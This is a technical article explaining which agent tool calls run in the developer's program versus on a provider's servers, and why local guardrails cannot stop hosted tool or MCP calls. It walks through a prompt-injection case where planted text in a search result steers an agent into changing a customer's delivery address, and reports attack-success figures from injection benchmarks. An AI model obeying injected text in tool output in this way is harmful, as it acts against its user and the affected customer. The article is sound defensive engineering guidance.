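# Provider-hosted tools and the limits of guardrails around local functions

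## Where an AI agent's tool calls run

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, using tools along the way. A tool is any operation that ordinary software performs for the model, such as looking up an order or searching the web. Most developers send requests over an API (an interface through which one program uses another) to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose servers run the model and generate the reply. A tool call can run in the developer's program or on the provider's servers, and a single agent can use both. Where a call runs matters for safety because developers usually put their checks in their own program, and calls that run on the provider's servers don't pass through it.

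### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes tool calling in five steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies its arguments. If the model responds with a tool call instead of an answer, the program runs the matching code and sends the output back in a second request. The model then gives a final answer or makes more calls.

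The call itself is a short piece of structured text. For a refund it might contain this:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40}}
```

No money has moved at this point, because a program still has to read the text, find the code with that name and run it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The code's output is then added to the model's context, the text from which the model generates what comes next. The model receives the schema before the call and the result after it, but never the code itself.

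In Anthropic's API, a response that needs the developer's program to act has the stop reason "tool_use", and the program keeps looping as long as responses have that stop reason. One response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does. This advice is also sound for developers writing checks, since code that inspects only the first call will miss the rest.

Well-formed arguments can still be wrong, even with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a user who asks about the weather without naming a place. The model may ask where, or it may fill in New York. "New York" is a valid location, so a schema will not catch the guess. Guessing is more expensive when the argument is the amount of a refund.

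When the provider executes the calls, it runs a similar loop on its own infrastructure. One request can trigger several web searches or code executions before the API responds, and the response includes a record of what ran. As of October 2026, Anthropic documents two main exceptions. If the loop reaches its iteration limit, the API returns a paused turn, which the developer's program sends back so that the model can continue. If the model makes one call for the provider and another for the developer's program in the same batch, the API responds before running the provider's call, then runs it once the program has returned its own results. The program therefore sees the provider's call before it runs instead of afterwards, but only when the model happens to batch the two calls.

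### Kinds of tool, sorted by who carries out the call

A *function tool* is a tool whose code is written by the developer and run by the developer's program. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool-use traffic is of this kind. The developer has a good deal of control over such a tool even before adding any checks. For example, OpenAI recommends leaving out of the schema every argument that the program already knows. If the customer has an order open on the screen, the program can supply the order number to the refund function itself, so the model can't name the wrong order.

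A *hosted tool* is a tool whose calls the provider runs. If the provider also supplies the tool, it is a *built-in hosted tool*. In the April 2026 version of OpenAI's *Tools*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, this group included web search, file search, image generation and code interpreter, which runs code that the model writes. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists equivalents including web search, web fetch and code execution. The developer turns on such a tool by adding an entry to the request, and normally writes no code to handle its calls.

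*Provider-defined local tools* are the easiest to misclassify. The provider fixes the format of the call, but the developer's program runs the tool. Anthropic has five: memory, bash (which runs shell commands), a text editor, computer use and browser use. Anthropic says it trained the model on these exact formats, so the model calls these tools more reliably than home-made equivalents. Anthropic lists them in the same table as web search, under the heading of tools that Anthropic provides, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that Anthropic runs them.

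The name of OpenAI's shell tool is not enough to determine where its commands run. If a developer gives the tool an executor, a function in the developer's own program that runs each command, it is a provider-defined local tool. If the developer instead points it at a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, the commands run there and it is a built-in hosted tool.

The providers' terms don't match these categories exactly. Anthropic's "client tools" include both function tools and provider-defined local tools, and its "server tools" are hosted tools. OpenAI also uses the term "hosted tools", but has separate headings for functions and for what it calls local runtime tools.

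### The Model Context Protocol

Many tools belong to third parties. A payment company or database vendor, for example, may want any agent to be able to use its service. The common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. By July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

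Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The *host* is the AI application, which enforces security policy and consent. It creates *clients*, each of which connects to one *server*, the program that offers the tools. A server can be a process on the same machine or a remote service. By design, it should receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host.

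Two messages do most of the work, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies both. With `tools/list` the client asks what the server offers, and the server replies with a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. With `tools/call` the client invokes one of them. Leaving out the version and client details that every request must also carry, a call to read a customer's record looks like this:

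```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_customer",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-881"}}}
```

The server returns the record as content, which the client passes on to the model. A server may change its list of tools over time and may show different tools to callers with different permissions. Since the version of 28 July 2026, the protocol has had no opening handshake and no session. Each request is self-contained, so a program that inspects MCP traffic can now identify the protocol version and client without having followed the connection from its start.

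The protocol doesn't specify whose software acts as the client. In an *application-run MCP connection*, the developer's own program is the client, so it requests the list of tools and sends each call. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* says that in this arrangement the developer's runtime owns the connection, the approvals and the network boundaries.

In a *provider-run MCP connection*, the developer puts the server's address in the request, and the provider's systems connect to the server and call its tools. OpenAI's *MCP servers* explains that the API fetches the list of tools and does not fetch it again while that list remains in the conversation. When the model emits a call, the API sends it to the server and puts the output into the model's context. By default, the API first issues an approval request, which pauses the call until the developer accepts or refuses it, but the developer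 can turn this off. Anthropic classes its equivalent, the MCP connector, as a server-side tool. Microsoft's agent documentation also distinguishes hosted MCP tools, which the provider's runtime invokes, from local ones.

When the provider runs the connection, it therefore takes over much of the host's job. The protocol assigns policy enforcement to the host, but the developer can enforce only what the provider's settings allow or what another program on the route to the server can check. That program is usually an MCP proxy, which applies rules to the messages it forwards.

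A server's location doesn't determine whether the provider or the application runs the connection to it. OpenAI offers a tunnel that connects its products to MCP servers behind a company's firewall, so a provider-run connection can reach a database in the developer's own building. An application can likewise run its own connection to a service on another continent.

### An example agent

A fictional online shop has a customer-support agent that answers questions about deliveries, issues refunds and keeps customer records up to date. The agent has eight tools, and the built-in ones are named after OpenAI's.

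| Tool | What it does | Kind | Who carries out the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | Returns the contents, price and delivery status of an order | Function tool | The shop's program |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back to a customer | Function tool | The shop's program |
| `web_search` | Searches the public web, for instance for a courier's notices | Built-in hosted tool | The provider |
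| `file_search` | Searches manuals and policies that the shop has uploaded | Built-in hosted tool | The provider |
| `code_interpreter` | Runs code that the model writes | Built-in hosted tool | The provider |
| `read_customer` | Reads a record in the customer database | Provider-run MCP connection | The provider |
| `update_customer` | Changes a record in the customer database | Provider-run MCP connection | The provider |
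| `shell` | Runs commands on one of the shop's machines | Provider-defined local tool | The shop's program |

The database's MCP server does the reading and writing for `read_customer` and `update_customer`, but both count as hosted tools because the provider's systems make the call. Three of the eight calls run locally, in the shop's program, and the other five run elsewhere. Both groups include dangerous calls, since `issue_refund` and `shell` are local and `update_customer` is hosted.

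### Guards, complete mediation and prompt injection

A *guard* is code outside the model that can allow, change or refuse a tool call or its result. A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than the order was worth", is text the model reads and may not follow, so it is not a guard.

Guards can run before or after a tool call. A *pre-call check* inspects the tool name and arguments and must finish before the call runs. For `issue_refund`, it could compare the amount with the price of the order and refuse anything higher. If it ran alongside the refund, it might find the problem only after the money had gone, too late to prevent it. A *result check* inspects a tool's output before the model reads it. For `lookup_order`, it could remove card details that the model doesn't need. Because a result check can't reverse what the tool has already done, it may be enough for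 a tool that only reads data, but not for one that pays out money.

A shop could write excellent checks for `issue_refund` and still have an unsafe agent if the agent can do the same damage another way. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes *complete mediation* among its design principles for secure systems, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. For an agent, this means that every relevant action passes through the guard, with no way around it. An agent with even one unguarded tool that can change customer records lacks complete mediation, however good the checks on its other tools are.

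Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The same warning applies to MCP servers. A developer who trusts a server can tell OpenAI's API to stop asking for approval, but OpenAI cautions that servers may change the behaviour of their tools unexpectedly.

Checks on an agent also have to withstand *prompt injection*, in which text the model reads steers it towards actions its user did not ask for. The agent loop puts tool output in the same context as the user's request, so a sentence planted on a web page can affect the model much as an instruction from the user would. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security survey of MCP servers on the public internet, credits Greshake and colleagues with documenting this indirect route through tool outputs. It also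 points out that models treat tool descriptions as trusted context. A hostile server can therefore inject text through its reply to `tools/list`, before the model has called any tool.

Suppose a customer asks the shop why a parcel is late, and `web_search` returns a page with planted text that leads the model to call `update_customer` and change a delivery address. The provider carries out both calls within a single request. Unless the shop has left approval requests on for the database, its program gets the provider's response only after the address has changed.

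## Why a guard around local functions cannot stop a hosted tool

Strict checks on the shop's own functions would not have protected the customer's address, because neither the web search nor the change to the database ran through those functions. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library that runs the agent loop inside the developer's program, has a guard made for tools, for example, but OpenAI lists the tools to which that guard doesn't apply.

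### The SDK's tool guardrails

OpenAI calls this guard a *tool guardrail*. The developer attaches it to a single function tool when defining that tool, and according to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *Guardrails*, it then runs on every call to the tool. An *input tool guardrail* is a pre-call check, and an *output tool guardrail* is a result check. In the Python version of the SDK, the shop's refund rule could look like this, with `order_price` standing for the shop's own price lookup:

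```python
@tool_input_guardrail
def refund_within_price(data):
    call = json.loads(data.context.tool_arguments)
    if call["amount"] > order_price(call["order_id"]):
        return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.reject_content(
            "The refund is higher than the price of the order.")
    return ToolGuardrailFunctionOutput.allow()

@function_tool(tool_input_guardrails=[refund_within_price])
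def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    ...
```

When the model calls `issue_refund`, the SDK runs the check and waits for one of three outcomes:

- Allow: the SDK goes on to the next guardrail, or to the refund itself if no guardrails are left.
- Reject with a message: the SDK skips the refund and gives the model the message in place of a result. The run continues.
- Raise an error: the SDK stops the whole run, and the shop's program has to deal with the error.

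A rejection suits honest mistakes because the model can correct the amount and try again. An error is better when the arguments suggest that someone has steered the agent, because the model can respond to a rejection by trying something else.

An output tool guardrail has the same three outcomes, but rejecting the output of `issue_refund` only changes the text that the model reads.

OpenAI says that hosted tools don't use this pipeline, and neither do the SDK's computer, shell and patch-applying tools. The Python SDK's *Guardrails* page lists the hosted tools as web search, file search, code interpreter, image generation and `HostedMCPTool`, the SDK's name for a provider-run MCP connection. The documentation for *mcp guardian ai*, a package that adds guards to MCP tools, says hosted tools don't use the pipeline because they are not `FunctionTool` objects in the SDK and so have no place for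 a developer to attach a check.

Even if OpenAI added a guardrail slot for hosted tools to the SDK, the slot would achieve nothing on its own, because the SDK doesn't run their calls.

### Two calls, event by event

The difference shows up when the events of a refund and a web search stand next to each other.

| Step | `issue_refund` | `web_search` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model generates the call | The model generates the call |
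| 2 | The API sends the call to the shop's program | The provider runs the search |
| 3 | The guard checks the call | The provider puts the result into the model's context |
| 4 | The shop's program pays the refund, unless the guard refuses | The model continues, perhaps with further hosted calls |
| 5 | The shop's program sends the result to the model | The API sends the shop's program the response, with a record of the search |

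After step 2 of the refund, the API has finished its response and the model generates nothing more until the shop's program sends another request. The guard can look up the order, contact a manager or wait overnight, and no money moves in the meantime.

The shop's program first learns of the search call at step 5. It can inspect the query then, but the query has already been sent. If the model included a customer's phone number, the number has left the conversation. Checking the result is also too late, because the model has already read it.

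Claude's API follows the same order. Anthropic's *Server tools* says a hosted call appears in the response as a `server_tool_use` block, normally followed by a block containing its result. Provider-run MCP connections work the same way, and OpenAI's Python documentation says they involve no further callback to the Python process.

Step 4 of the search makes the shop example dangerous because it allowed the call to `update_customer`. Even a shop that carefully read every response before sending its next request would have found the bad search result and the changed address at the same time.

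### A guard works only if the call waits for it

A guard can prevent a call only if the call waits for the guard's decision. Calls to function tools wait because the developer's program runs them. Hosted calls don't wait for that program unless the provider offers a setting that makes them wait, such as approval requests. Without such a setting, no code in the developer's program can prevent an individual hosted call.

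As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of cybersecurity agents to enforce limits "at the boundary where side effects occur". When a hosted tool runs a web search or changes an address, that boundary is outside the developer's program.

For more than two decades, computer scientists have studied what a runtime monitor can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies that theory to agents. It defines a *gate* as a function that receives the actions carried out so far, the action now proposed and, if the rule calls for judgement, scores from a classifier. The gate then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another, and it must do so before an irreversible action takes effect. A gate is *sound* if the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and *transparent* if it never interferes with a run that would have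 obeyed the rule.

Ray first considers a gate that can check without error every fact a rule depends on. Such a gate can be both sound and transparent for *safety* properties, provided it can recognise a violation from the record so far. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and no later action can repair it. Examples include "Never refund more than the price of the order" and a daily limit on refunds to each customer, which the gate can enforce by keeping a running total.

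The rule "Follow every refund with a confirmation email" is not a safety property, because at any moment the email might still be on its way. The gate can't take back a refund if the email never comes, and blocking the refund to be certain would also interfere with runs in which the email would have followed. A more powerful monitor, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, can enforce such a rule by holding the payment back and releasing it once the confirmation appears. Ray's gate can't do this because it must decide on each action as it comes.

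Ray also cites 2013 work by Basin and colleagues that distinguishes actions a monitor can control from actions it can only observe. The shop's program can control `issue_refund` but can only observe `web_search`. "Never send a customer's phone number to a search engine" is a safety property, and a gate that checked each search before it ran could enforce it. The shop's program can't do this because it receives the record of a search only after the search has run.

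The program does control whether to send a request, so it could refuse to send any that might lead to a bad search. That would be sound in Ray's sense but far from transparent, because it would also block the harmless searches the shop turned the tool on for.

A local guard can enforce a rule about hosted calls if the step that would break the rule is local. For example, the shop could forbid refunds once a web search in the same conversation has returned a page from an unfamiliar site. By the time an `issue_refund` call reaches the shop's program, the program has received the record of earlier searches, so the guard can refuse the refund if that record lists the pages returned. The rule doesn't stop the search and will hold up some legitimate refunds, but it prevents text on an unfamiliar page from leading straight to a payment.

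All this assumes that the gate's decisions are correct. Comparing a refund with a price is easy, but many rules need another model to judge whether a call looks legitimate, and Ray found that adding such a judge can make an agent worse at its tasks. Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With no gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge, only 4 did, but the gate blocked 78% of calls and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls but let 30 attacks through, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having no gate.

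Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In a paired rerun of 389 tasks, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only with it. A developer who tests a guard only on recorded calls will miss this effect.

### Seeing a hosted call before it finishes

With an ordinary response, the developer's program normally receives a record of hosted calls after they have run. The program can still log the record, raise an alarm, tighten its checks on later local calls or decline to send the next request.

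Streaming gives a better view because the API sends the response in pieces as the model generates it. In Claude's API, a hosted call that the model makes directly streams in the same way as a call to a function tool. An event opens the block, the arguments follow in fragments, and the result arrives later as one complete block. A program that reads the stream may therefore receive a suspicious query before the result.

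Closing the connection at that moment does not reliably stop the search, because the API doesn't wait for the program to read the arguments before running it. The search may start before the program disconnects, without the program detecting it. Anthropic's description of these streaming events includes no guarantee that disconnecting will cancel a call, and it covers only calls that the model makes directly. By default, code running in Anthropic's container calls the versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools from February 2026 onwards.

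OpenAI says that streaming doesn't create a separate approval system. It also says that if a streamed run pauses for approval, the program should let the run settle before handling the pending calls.

A mixed batch of hosted and local calls looks more promising, since Claude's API returns it before running the hosted one. If the shop's agent ran on Claude, part of such a response might look like this:

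```json
{"stop_reason": "tool_use",
 "content": [
   {"type": "server_tool_use", "id": "srvtoolu_01",
    "name": "web_search",
    "input": {"query": "parcel delays Leeds"}},
   {"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01",
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "input": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40}}]}
```

The only sign that the search is still pending is that the response contains no result for `srvtoolu_01`. To continue, the program sends back only the result of `issue_refund`, along with the same list of tools. The API runs the search at the start of that request. If the program removes `web_search` from the list to try to cancel the search, the API returns an error.

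The developer can still block the search here, but only by abandoning the whole turn. If the program never continues, the search never runs, but the model never receives the result of the refund either. A developer who wants this option should have the program check for pending hosted calls before it runs any local ones. Otherwise the program may pay the refund, abandon the turn and start again without the payment in the model's context.

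The same limits apply to a paused turn (stop reason `pause_turn`), which can also end with a hosted call that has not run. The program can't drop that tool from the list when it sends the turn back. Calls through Anthropic's MCP connector can also be left pending in a mixed batch. The program can't use any of these cases as a reliable guard, because a hosted call may not be left pending.

In the mixed case, the call also appears in one response and its result in the next, and Anthropic doesn't repeat the call beside the result. Logging code therefore has to match the two by their shared identifier. Code that expects each result to follow its call will record a search that apparently never finished, then a result with no matching call.

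### What input and output guardrails still do

The SDK has two other kinds of guardrail, which developers attach to agents instead of tools. An *input guardrail* checks the user's message to the first agent in a workflow, and an *output guardrail* checks the last agent's answer. Either can raise an error that halts the run.

By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent. This saves time, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the guardrail trips. The developer can set `run_in_parallel=False` in Python, or `runInParallel: false` in JavaScript, to make the agent wait until the guardrail finishes. In this blocking mode, the guardrail can prevent hosted calls, because if it trips, the program never sends the request that would have allowed them.

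But an input guardrail has to decide from the user's message, before the model has chosen any tools. In the shop example, the message was an ordinary question about a late parcel. The planted text arrived later, in a search result, which an input guardrail doesn't check.

Parallel guardrails have had problems even with tools that the SDK runs itself. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a fix that stops streamed tool execution once the SDK detects that an input guardrail has been triggered, which implies that earlier versions could keep running tools after that point. No fix in the SDK can undo a search that the provider has already run.

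Output guardrails always run after the agent has finished. The shop could use one to keep a card number out of a reply, but it would not restore an address that the agent had changed while preparing that reply.

Arcjet, a company that sells guards for agents, describes a team that adds an input guardrail and then asks why a refund tool still ran. The guardrail had screened the incoming text, but no check had authorised the refund. Developers can make this mistake with local tools too, but there they can fix it with a tool guardrail.

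### Local calls that the guardrails miss

OpenAI's list of exclusions combines two problems. A tool guardrail can't reach `web_search` because the call runs outside the shop's program. It doesn't cover `shell` because OpenAI hasn't connected that tool to the guardrail pipeline. The shop's own program runs the `shell` commands, so the shop can fix this gap without OpenAI's help.

The simplest fix is to put a check in the executor that the shop supplies for the tool. The executor can compare each command with a list of permitted ones and, if the command isn't on the list, return a refusal instead of running it. The shop would lose this check if it moved the tool to a container on OpenAI's servers.

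Even specialists can confuse hosted tools with local ones. The *mcp guardian ai* documentation lists the computer tool among OpenAI's hosted tools, but *ツール*, the Japanese edition of OpenAI's SDK page on tools, groups it with the shell and patch-applying tools, which run in the developer's environment. A reader who trusted the package's list might not try to guard the computer tool, even though a local guard can cover it.

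Handoffs are another local step that tool guardrails don't check, because the SDK runs them through a separate pipeline. In a handoff, one agent passes the conversation to another, as when a support agent transfers a customer to a returns agent. The guardrails still run on the second agent's function tools if the developer has attached them there. OpenAI therefore recommends placing validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, instead of relying on checks at the start and end of the workflow.

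A developer can also turn an agent into a tool for another agent, with a method called `as_tool()` in Python. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, the method's declared return type has been a function tool since version 0.9.0, but the Python guardrails page says the method doesn't directly offer guardrail options. A developer can work around this by writing an ordinary function tool that starts the second agent and attaching a guardrail to that tool. This guardrail checks only the request to start the agent. The second agent's function tools need their own guardrails, and function-tool guardrails can't check either agent's hosted tools.

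OpenAI's wording is least clear about MCP tools that the developer's own program calls. The Python page excludes `HostedMCPTool` by name but doesn't mention these tools. It also says that guardrails apply only to function tools "created with `function_tool`", whereas MCP tools come from a server. It is safer to assume that these tools have no guardrail until the developer adds one.

A developer can guard a tool call that passes through the developer's own program. The package behind *mcp guardian ai* converts each tool from a locally connected MCP server into a `FunctionTool` object, which has a slot for checks. The only reason a local guard cannot check the shop's `read_customer` and `update_customer` calls is that the provider runs the connection. If the shop's program ran the connection to the same database server, a local guard could check both calls before the program sent them.

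### Before-call hooks in other frameworks

Many other agent frameworks have a *hook*, a point at which the framework calls the developer's code before running a tool. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes the Open Agent Passport, a common standard for checks at this point. The passport is a signed list of what an agent may do, with limits such as a maximum payment. The hook checks each call against the passport and a set of fixed rules, and refuses the call if the passport is invalid or no rule set applies. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds in Uchibeke's tests of the hosted version.

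Uchibeke lists working integrations with several products, including the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. In each, the tool waits for the decision before running. The hooks don't all cover the same calls, and the name of Cursor's hook, `beforeShellExecution`, refers only to shell commands. Google's Agent Development Kit has a similar hook, `before_tool_callback`.

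Uchibeke tested the passport in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but Uchibeke describes that policy as having no permitted capabilities and a limit of zero dollars. The strict-policy result therefore shows that no one got past the hook by persuading the model, but it does not measure how well the rules would separate good transfers from bad ones. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.

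The passport's guarantee that no call can bypass the check depends on the stated assumption that the framework correctly invokes the hook. Uchibeke has in mind a framework that an attacker has compromised, but a hosted tool creates the same gap even when nothing is compromised. The framework can block only the calls it executes, so a hook that runs before every local call can still miss every hosted one.

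Even when a hook approves a local call, it can miss what the call does next. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA guidance that an application loses visibility once control passes to a subprocess. If the shop's guard approves a `shell` command that starts a script, the script may then do things that no hook will check. Uchibeke therefore recommends combining hooks with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach.

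As of October 2026, Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* describes adapters for the Python and JavaScript versions of the SDK. The Python adapter attaches an input tool guardrail to a function tool, while the JavaScript adapter wraps the function through which the SDK runs the tool. If an adapter can't get a decision, it refuses the call by default. Arcjet says the adapters can't refuse handoffs or calls to hosted tools, MCP servers, computer and shell tools, or agents used as tools.

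Arcjet also warns developers against using the SDK's tool-start event to refuse calls. The event only reports that a tool is starting, and the tool doesn't wait for a reply.

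## Finding out which tools the guard covers

A developer can find out which tools a guard can stop by writing an inventory with one row for each tool and then testing whether it is right. A tool's name or the presence of a tool object in the developer's code rarely shows whether a guard can stop the tool.

### Making the inventory

The best starting point is the list of tools in the outgoing request. The source code is less reliable because a framework may add or convert entries before it sends the request.

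One entry in that list can stand for several tools. An MCP entry brings in every tool on the server unless the request names a subset. xAI's *Remote MCP Tools* gives the example of a server with ten tools, which needs ten rows. OpenAI's API returns an `mcp_list_tools` item that shows which tools it imported. Anthropic's computer use and browser use entries each contain a fixed set of smaller tools. Some of these share names, such as `screenshot`, so Anthropic tells developers to identify a call by the names of both the set and the tool. A guard that matches only the tool's name could apply the wrong rule.

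The list can also leave tools out. Web search is on by default in Claude Managed Agents, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, so the developer has to add a row for it even though no line of code mentions it.

Each row then answers five questions:

1. Who carries out the call?
2. Who opens the network connection?
3. Who holds the credential that the tool uses?
4. Does the call wait for the developer?
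5. Which arguments and results can the developer's program read, and when?

The second answer shows where a firewall or proxy could be placed. It can differ from the first because a shell command that runs in the developer's program may start another program that opens its own connections.

The developer should record who can read each credential as well as who uses it. In a provider-run MCP connection, the developer typically gives the provider an access token for the server. According to OpenAI, its API doesn't store this token, so the program has to send it with every request. In some other setups, the token sits in the environment where the agent's code runs, and OpenAI's *MCP connections* warns that code running there can read it. An agent with a shell there could use the token without going through the MCP tool or any check on it.

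The fourth answer has to come from the actual settings. OpenAI asks for approval of MCP calls by default, but its quickstart example sets `require_approval` to `"never"` because the example only searches public documentation. A developer who copies the example for a customer database turns off the only setting that made calls wait for approval.

### The main tools of four providers

The table below covers tools as of October 2026. It leaves out function tools because they work the same way with all four providers. The Google rows are based on the company's *Using Tools with Gemini API*, dated 28 April 2026. The rows for xAI, which makes the Grok models, are based on several pages dated between March and October.

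| Provider | Tools | Who carries out the call | Does the call wait for the developer? | What the developer's program can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Web search, file search, code interpreter, image generation | OpenAI | No | A record of the call in the response |
| OpenAI | Remote MCP | OpenAI | Yes, unless the developer turns approval requests off | Arguments in the approval request; arguments and output after the call |
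| OpenAI | Shell | OpenAI in a hosted container; otherwise the developer's program | Only when it runs locally | Commands before they run, if local |
| OpenAI | Apply patch, computer use | The developer's program | Yes | Arguments before the call, results before the model |
| Anthropic | Web search, web fetch, code execution, tool search, advisor | Anthropic | No, though a mixed batch can leave a call pending | A record of the call, normally with its result |
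| Anthropic | MCP connector | Anthropic | No, with the same exception | A record of the call, normally with its result |
| Anthropic | Memory, bash, text editor, computer use, browser use | The developer's program | Yes | Arguments before the call, results before the model |
| Google | Google Search, Google Maps, URL context, file search, code execution | Google | No | The final answer and its sources; calls and results too when the request also has function tools |
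| Google | Computer use | The developer's program | Yes | Arguments before the call, results before the model |
| xAI | Web search, X search, code execution, collections search | xAI | No | Arguments during streaming; results only on request |
| xAI | Remote MCP | xAI | No | Arguments during streaming; output depends on the API |

A record of a call may not include the returned text in a readable form. Anthropic's web search gives the program the query and each page's address and title, but encrypts the page content. If a page contained planted text, the shop could log which page the model had read but couldn't scan the logged content for that text.

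xAI's documentation needs careful reading here. xAI's *Tool Usage Details* says the API doesn't return the outputs of server-side tools. xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*, updated on the same day, says this is only the default and lists the settings that turn outputs on. For MCP calls, the outputs always come back through one of xAI's two interfaces (the Responses API), while the other returns them only if the developer asks. xAI also doesn't support `require_approval`, although its Responses API is compatible with OpenAI's. A shop that moved its agent from OpenAI to xAI would therefore lose its approval requests.

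Google's list of built-in tools doesn't include an MCP connection, though a notice on the same page mentions MCP support in its Deep Research agent. Gemini can combine built-in tools with function tools in one turn, and Google says the order in which they run depends on the prompt and the model's decisions, so a developer can't count on a pending function call to delay a search.

### The example agent

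Suppose the online shop uses OpenAI's tools and copied the quickstart setting, so approval requests are off for its customer database. Its inventory looks like this:

| Tool | Who opens the connection | Who holds the credential | Does the call wait for the shop? | When the shop can read the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` | The shop's program | The shop | Yes | Before the call |
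| `web_search`, `file_search`, `code_interpreter` | OpenAI | The shop supplies none for the tool | No | During streaming or after the call |
| `read_customer`, `update_customer` | OpenAI | The shop, which sends a token to OpenAI with each request | No | During streaming or after the call |
| `shell` | The command itself, from the shop's machine | Any account that the command can use | Yes | Before the call |

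The SDK's tool guardrails cover only 2 of the 8 tools, `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`. If the shop adds a check to its own shell executor, its guards cover 3 of the 8.

Counting calls gives a different figure. In an invented sample of 1,000 calls, the 2 tools with guardrails account for 320, or 32%. Adding `shell` raises this to 32.5%, because the agent used it only 5 times.

Neither share measures risk. If the shop could guard `web_search`, its coverage of calls would rise from 32% to 67%, but the planted text in the earlier example might still arrive through another tool and lead to a changed address. Guarding `shell` would barely raise that coverage, yet one bad command could do more damage than hundreds of bad searches. The call counts also reflect ordinary use, whereas an attacker will try to steer the agent towards whichever tool is most useful for the attack.

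It is more informative to rank the tools by the harm that one bad call could do:

| Rank | Tool | Calls in 1,000 | What one bad call could do | Can the SDK's guardrails refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `shell` | 5 | Delete files or expose passwords on the shop's machine | No |
| 2 | `update_customer` | 15 | Send a customer's parcels to a stranger | No |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | 20 | Pay out money that the shop doesn't owe | Yes |
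| 4 | `web_search` | 350 | Send personal data to a search engine, or bring in planted text | No |
| 5 | `read_customer` | 70 | Put a customer's personal data into the model's context | No |
| 6 | `code_interpreter` | 60 | Get a calculation wrong, or send data out if its container has network access | No |
| 7 | `lookup_order` | 300 | Reveal another customer's order | Yes |
| 8 | `file_search` | 180 | Return the wrong policy | No |

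The top three tools make up 4% of the calls, and the guardrails can refuse calls to only one of those tools. The exact order is debatable. A shop whose `shell` runs in a locked-down sandbox might rank it much lower, and a shop that sells medicines might rank `read_customer` near the top.

Ranking calls one at a time also understates the risk of combining them. `read_customer` does little harm while the data stays in the conversation, but a later `web_search` could send that data outside it. The shop should therefore mark which tools bring in untrusted text, which read private data and which can send data out. An agent that can do all three needs more care than its worst-ranked call suggests.

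### Rows that are easy to get wrong

*An omitted setting.* OpenAI's Agents API runs the agent loop for the developer, and an MCP entry for it might look like this:

```json
{"type": "mcp", "server_label": "customer_db",
 "transport": {"type": "http",
               "server_url": "https://db.shop.example/mcp"}}
```

The entry omits `connection_origin`, the setting that determines who connects to the server. If the developer leaves it out of an HTTP entry, OpenAI makes the connection. If the server is on a private network, the mistake may show up as a failure, though by default the agent continues without the server. If the server is on the public internet, the connection succeeds, so the developer has no reason to recheck the entry.

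From version `web_search_20260209` of the web search tool onwards, Claude can write code that filters search results before they reach its context. Anthropic sets up the code execution automatically, so the developer doesn't have to list it as a tool. An inventory built from the tools listed in the request will therefore include web search but miss code execution. Setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]` makes Claude call the search tool directly, without this filtering.

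The program's logs may not show the code either. A library from Symfony, a PHP framework, converts Anthropic's responses into its own format but, according to Symfony, doesn't convert the blocks that this code execution produces. Since the March 2026 version of the search tool, developers can also have the API omit records of searches that completed code has already used, which makes responses smaller but leaves fewer calls to audit.

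OpenAI has a related feature, Programmatic Tool Calling, in which the model writes JavaScript that calls tools. It is on by default in the Agents API. Tool calls made from code may still pass through a local guard. In Anthropic's version, when the code calls a function tool, the call still reaches the developer's program, with a `caller` field that shows where it came from. The inventory should record calls from code as a second route to the tool so that the developer can test it.

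A model gateway is a service that passes requests from one program to several model providers. Developers often put filters and logs in a gateway, but calls to hosted tools don't pass through it. Opper's *Provider server-side tools* describes a gateway that forwards hosted tools unchanged. Such a gateway can remove a tool from the request but can't refuse an individual call.

Other gateways run some tools themselves. The cloud company DigitalOcean uses an outside service, Exa.ai, to fetch web pages for most models, but passes the request to Anthropic when the model is Claude, according to its *How to Use Server-Side Tools* (last verified on 16 October 2026). A developer who changes only the model name can therefore change which company fetches the page.

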